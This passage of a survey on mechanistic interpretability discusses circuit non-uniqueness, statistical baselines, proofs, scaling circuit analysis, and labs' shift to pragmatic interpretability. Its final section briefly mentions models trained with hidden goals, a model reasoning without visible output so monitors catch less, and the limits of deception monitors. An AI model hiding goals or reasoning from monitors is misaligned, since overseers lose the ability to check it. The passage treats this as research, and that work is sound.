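Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, on average. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA.

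When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. XOR has only four input combinations, so it constrains an explanation much less than language does. These counts are therefore weak evidence of how many explanations would fit a language model.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their union. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the other name on every prompt. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits.

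The smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found is a reason to doubt their conclusion that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. Its three edges run from the embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It is right 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of names it attends to. Because the circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, the head should attend equally to every position, so it probably lowers the repeated name's logit twice and the correct name's once. If so, the circuit finds the answer through a head that works against the correct answer in the full model.

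A stricter target narrows the choice. With another search method, the two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when training rewarded only the choice of name, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution. (Overlap here and below means shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit.)

### Consistent or specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit stays the same from one example to the next and whether it is specific to that task. They tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. They took the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in that top 10% for at least half of the examples.

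In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

| Units | Search method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
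| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but barely consistent. Whole-component circuits lack specificity partly because removing an entire MLP layer damages almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Using SAE features didn't solve the problem, since they behaved much like neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

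The search method affected the circuit more than the task did. For whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

The way researchers compare circuits can also change their conclusions. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short formal proofs. They compared the ten most important heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was 0.67 when the software broke ties by head number, but 0.03 when ties were broken at random. Many heads had the same score, so using head number tended to pick the same heads in both models, which made it look as if the models shared a circuit.

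Some conclusions were more stable. Three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning ranked in the same order by circuit size when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently.

Someone who says that a circuit is *the* mechanism needs a unique explanation, but, as Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not.

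### Models with known answers

Researchers can avoid the question of which circuit is right by building a model whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights. Its models are unnaturally tidy because each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. InterpBench, from 2024, instead trains transformers so that swapping a variable has the effect the algorithm implies, and components outside the chosen circuit have no effect. Their weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

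These models are useful for exposing faults in a method, such as ACDC's poor results with corrupted activations. A method's success on them is harder to interpret, partly because InterpBench's training deliberately removes the backup heads and shared components that make GPT-2 hard to explain. ACDC did better on its compiled models with zeros, but that doesn't show that zeros are a good replacement in GPT-2. Scoring a method against one built-in circuit also assumes that there is only one right answer, as Chen and colleagues note.

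*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits to determine whether each one preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is free of unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had built into models met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

### The dead salmon

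In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it tested thousands of points without correcting for chance. Méloux and other researchers cite this result as a warning for interpretability. If a method also finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, its success on a trained network is no evidence that the network learned anything. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and testing it against alternatives such as a random network.

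Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps and some scores for SAE features fail this check against a random network. The random network should match the trained one in architecture and in the scale of its weights, because otherwise it is too easy to beat. Its score need not be zero, since random layers still pass on much of the input, so the result should be judged by how much better the trained network scores.

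Comparisons between circuits also need a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped almost as much, at 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap there is weak evidence that the extraction is reproducible.

### Compact proofs

All of these tests sample inputs, so they can miss rare failures, whereas a proof covers every input. Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 how to use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They studied 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, checking every input takes about 16.8 million runs. If the explanation is that a head attends to the largest number and copies it, a proof can use this to bound the worst case for whole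 groups of inputs instead of checking each one.

The length of the proof and the strength of the bound together measure how good the explanation is. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but the bounds were stronger when the explanation matched the model more closely.

The main obstacle to these proofs is noise. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small terms, each of which raises or lowers the right answer's lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, together they typically change the lead by about 0.1, but in the worst case they reduce it by 1. A model whose right answer leads by 0.5 would almost always be correct, but the proof would fail unless it ruled out the worst case. Such errors add up over layers, and these proofs have so far covered only toy models. Even a successful proof doesn't show that its explanation is the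 only one, since a different explanation might support an equally good bound.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This layer contains information about X | A probe works on new kinds of data and beats both a probe on a random network and a classifier that sees only the text |
| This component matters for the task | Replacing it with values from real inputs does more harm than replacing random components of the same type |
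| This circuit is specific to the task | Removing it harms this task more than removing other tasks' circuits does |
| This direction represents variable X | Swaps chosen in advance give the predicted answers on new names and wordings, and the same method fails on a random network |
| The model uses this algorithm | Swaps of every variable work, performance survives random replacement of everything else, and rival algorithms do worse |
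| This circuit is the only mechanism | The evidence for the algorithm, plus a failed search for a different circuit that passes the same tests |
| Two models share a circuit | Their overlap exceeds that of random circuits of the same size and survives changes to the search method and to how ties are broken |
| The model never fails on a set of inputs | A proof, or a check of every input |

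## Moving an analysis from a small model to a large one

Most published circuits come from models far smaller than the ones people use. When a researcher repeats a circuit analysis on a larger model, the tool may need too much compute, the model may use a different circuit, the original explanation may no longer fit even though the circuit looks familiar, or the manual work may take too long. The best way to find out which of these problems occur is to repeat the analysis at several sizes within one family of models, such as Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same data.

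### What to measure at each size

The increase in compute is the easiest change to predict. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 heads and about 600 times as many parameters. Patching every head one at a time takes about 36 times as many runs in Chinchilla, and each run takes roughly 600 times as much compute, so the total rises about 21,000-fold. Attribution patching needs the same number of passes in both models, so its compute rises only about 600-fold. But its estimates may be less accurate in the larger model, so it is worth checking them at each size by patching a sample of components directly.

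Researchers comparing circuits across model sizes have to match heads by what they do, because head 9.9 in one model has no particular relation to head 9.9 in another. They can give every head the same tests, such as whether it attends to the right name and whether its OV matrix copies names, and then check whether the same kinds of head affect each other in the same way in both models.

To test whether an explanation transfers to a larger model, the researcher should first study the small model and write the explanation as a rule that predicts the effects of particular interventions and prompt changes. The researcher should then apply the rule to the larger model without adjusting it, because an explanation that needs a new exception at every size isn't transferring.

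A log of the hours spent and the number of components someone had to interpret individually is enough to measure human effort. AI agents can reduce the hours, but then someone has to check the agents' work.

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Some behaviours don't appear in small models, so their analysis can't start there. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The 70-billion-parameter model picked the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, although it reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters. Even on questions that required no knowledge, only the largest model beat chance.

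The researchers studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is correct. For each component, they calculated its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit, minus its average contribution to the logits of all four letters. These contributions add up, so one forward pass per prompt is enough to calculate them all. Just 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive total. Copying the outputs of these 45 components from one prompt into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's answer.

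In the main route, "content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the right option to the last position, and "correct letter" heads then use it to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Patching one content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, had a much larger effect than expected from its direct contribution, because it works mainly through the correct letter heads.

So the tools worked on a model of this size, at least for finding the last part of the circuit. The researchers then tried to work out what the correct letter heads' queries and keys represent. After subtracting the average query and the average key, they could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. This is not very surprising, because the heads had only four letters to tell apart, and four points minus their average always fit in three dimensions.

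Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introduction | Little difference |
| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P | The three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to help |

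With the new labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter, which weakens attention. As a made-up example, suppose the right label scores 4 and the other three score 0, so the right one gets 95% of the attention. If the query and the key both shrink by 30%, its score falls to 1.96 and its share to 70%.

The researchers summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, with variables for the number of each item and the number of the correct one. They warn that the variable names are only approximately right, and that the code would poorly predict how the heads behave on unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. A reader who saw only the code and the results on ordinary questions would probably think the explanation was complete.

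### The same tasks at different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four simple tasks, including IOI and completing a range of years, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits at many points during training on 300 billion tokens, each time looking for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

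Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head took over from the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence. The model's performance hardly changed, but a list of heads and their roles from one checkpoint can be out of date at the next.

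The algorithm was more stable. The researchers scored each step of the IOI circuit by dividing the effect of disabling the heads that should carry it out by the effect of disabling every component that could influence the same point. Effects of 1.2 and 2.0, for example, would give a score of 60%. Scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed.

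This is good evidence that the known steps matter at every size tested. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is the same, because with a score of 60% another mechanism could also be involved, and the tests cover only known steps. Pythia-160M's circuit also had no duplicate-token heads, though those of larger models did. In GPT-2 small, heads that suppress repeated words work against the right answer, but in Pythia they help by making the wrong name less likely, so applying the GPT-2 account to Pythia would get the sign of their effect wrong.

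Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the task with years. This suggests that analyzing larger models also takes more human effort, unless many of the extra components do the same job. But the larger models' circuits changed less during training.

Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied one model family and tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer, as Chinchilla does, is one such task, and we can't learn how a larger model does something by studying Pythia-160M if Pythia-160M can't do it.

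### Attention design and the size of circuits

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that size is not the main obstacle. The study compares models that use standard attention, where every head has its own queries, keys and values, with models that use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h heads and n sets, each group contains r = h/n heads, and head i computes

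output_i = softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d_head) V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 6 share the first set, heads 7 to 13 share the second, and so on. Designers share sets between heads so that the model stores only a seventh as many keys and values while generating text as it would if each head had its own set.

Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance:

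| Model | Attention | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M couldn't do this induction task, so its figure there means little. The factual questions are ones that all models in a family could answer.)

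The gap between the two families is large, and model size explains little of it. It is unclear whether attention design is the cause, because the six models effectively provide only two cases to compare. All the Pythia models share one design and one training set, and all the Qwen models share another. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their tokenisers and training recipes, and that settling the question would take matched models trained with and without grouped attention. The factual prompts also had a different format for each family.

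The removals may not be comparable either. For factual recall, the most important heads in the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, were numbers 7, 6 and 0 in their layers. Each is the first head in its group, which would happen by chance about once in 300 times. A likely explanation is that each removal disabled the values shared by the whole group, so all its heads got the same score and the first was listed first. If so, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled up to 42 heads, more than the 28 disabled in Pythia-6.9B. Removing Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven would make the comparison fairer.

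It is also unclear what the single Qwen head does. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first attention layer, on which all later layers depend. Removing it may stop the model from processing the prompt properly, whatever the task. This remains possible even though Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no such damage. Testing the model on unrelated text with the head removed would help. A circuit that depends on one essential head is also not necessarily easy to explain, since it can still contain many other components.

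Venkatesh describes the move to the first layer as a phase transition above a critical size, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. It is safer to compare model families as well as sizes before concluding that large models are harder to analyse.

### What two laboratories decided

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering. More compute would remove few of the obstacles listed there. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair obscures the results of interventions. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, call tools and hold multi-turn conversations, and a circuit for a single token covers very little of this.

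Nanda's team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which researchers can score today as stand-ins for a goal they can't yet test. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team learned little in early 2024 from trying to improve SAEs' reconstruction scores, and much more once it tried to put the SAEs to use.

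A project that the team supervised illustrates the kind of explanation it now looks for. Researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The base model could continue from "Wait" fairly well by itself, so the researchers let it write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. A steering vector then triggered the backtracking. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The result helps explain what training added, without identifying any attention heads.

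Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, so reading its output may catch fewer problems. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why a model did something harmful.

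Lindsey says full explanations have proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These decisions are informative because both teams had spent years on the more ambitious goal and had access to very large models. But they are also judgements about what is most useful now. A team that expects powerful AI soon could reasonably make the same choice even if it thought full explanations would be possible in 20 years.

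### The case for continuing

Critics of this change worry about the effects of rewarding only practical results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods carry extra burdens, yet people compare them with simpler methods that don't. Work then survives because it beats the simpler methods, rather than because it taught people the most about the model. The paper also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

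DeepMind's proposal partly addresses this because a correct prediction about an intervention counts as a proxy task, so an accurate account of a circuit could pass. But the team also wants validation that isn't phrased purely in interpretability terms, so a finding that is useful only for making later explanations possible would get little credit.

A reader who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning research around its expected impact at all. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Others answered that most progress comes from modest steps, and that open-ended curiosity also helped to create the AI systems that now cause concern. Newton and Darwin are also examples chosen because they succeeded,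 so they show that unplanned research can have an enormous impact but not how often it does.

Cammarata gives a more specific reason for optimism, which is that a model's parts may already be readable. If people can understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters, they don't need to train a second network to untangle them, and AI agents could run the experiments in large numbers. The human effort needed to explain each behaviour might then stop growing with model size. The Chinchilla study is a reason for caution, because the names it gave to variables seemed sensible but turned out to be only partly right when the labels changed.

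Some goals may also require a full explanation. Nanda says the field once hoped to reverse engineer a model so completely that people could be sure it contained no deception. He now considers that aim too narrow. A monitor can be useful without a full explanation, but catching most deception doesn't prove that there is none. DeepMind's team calls the older goal one bet among several and doesn't ask anyone to abandon it.
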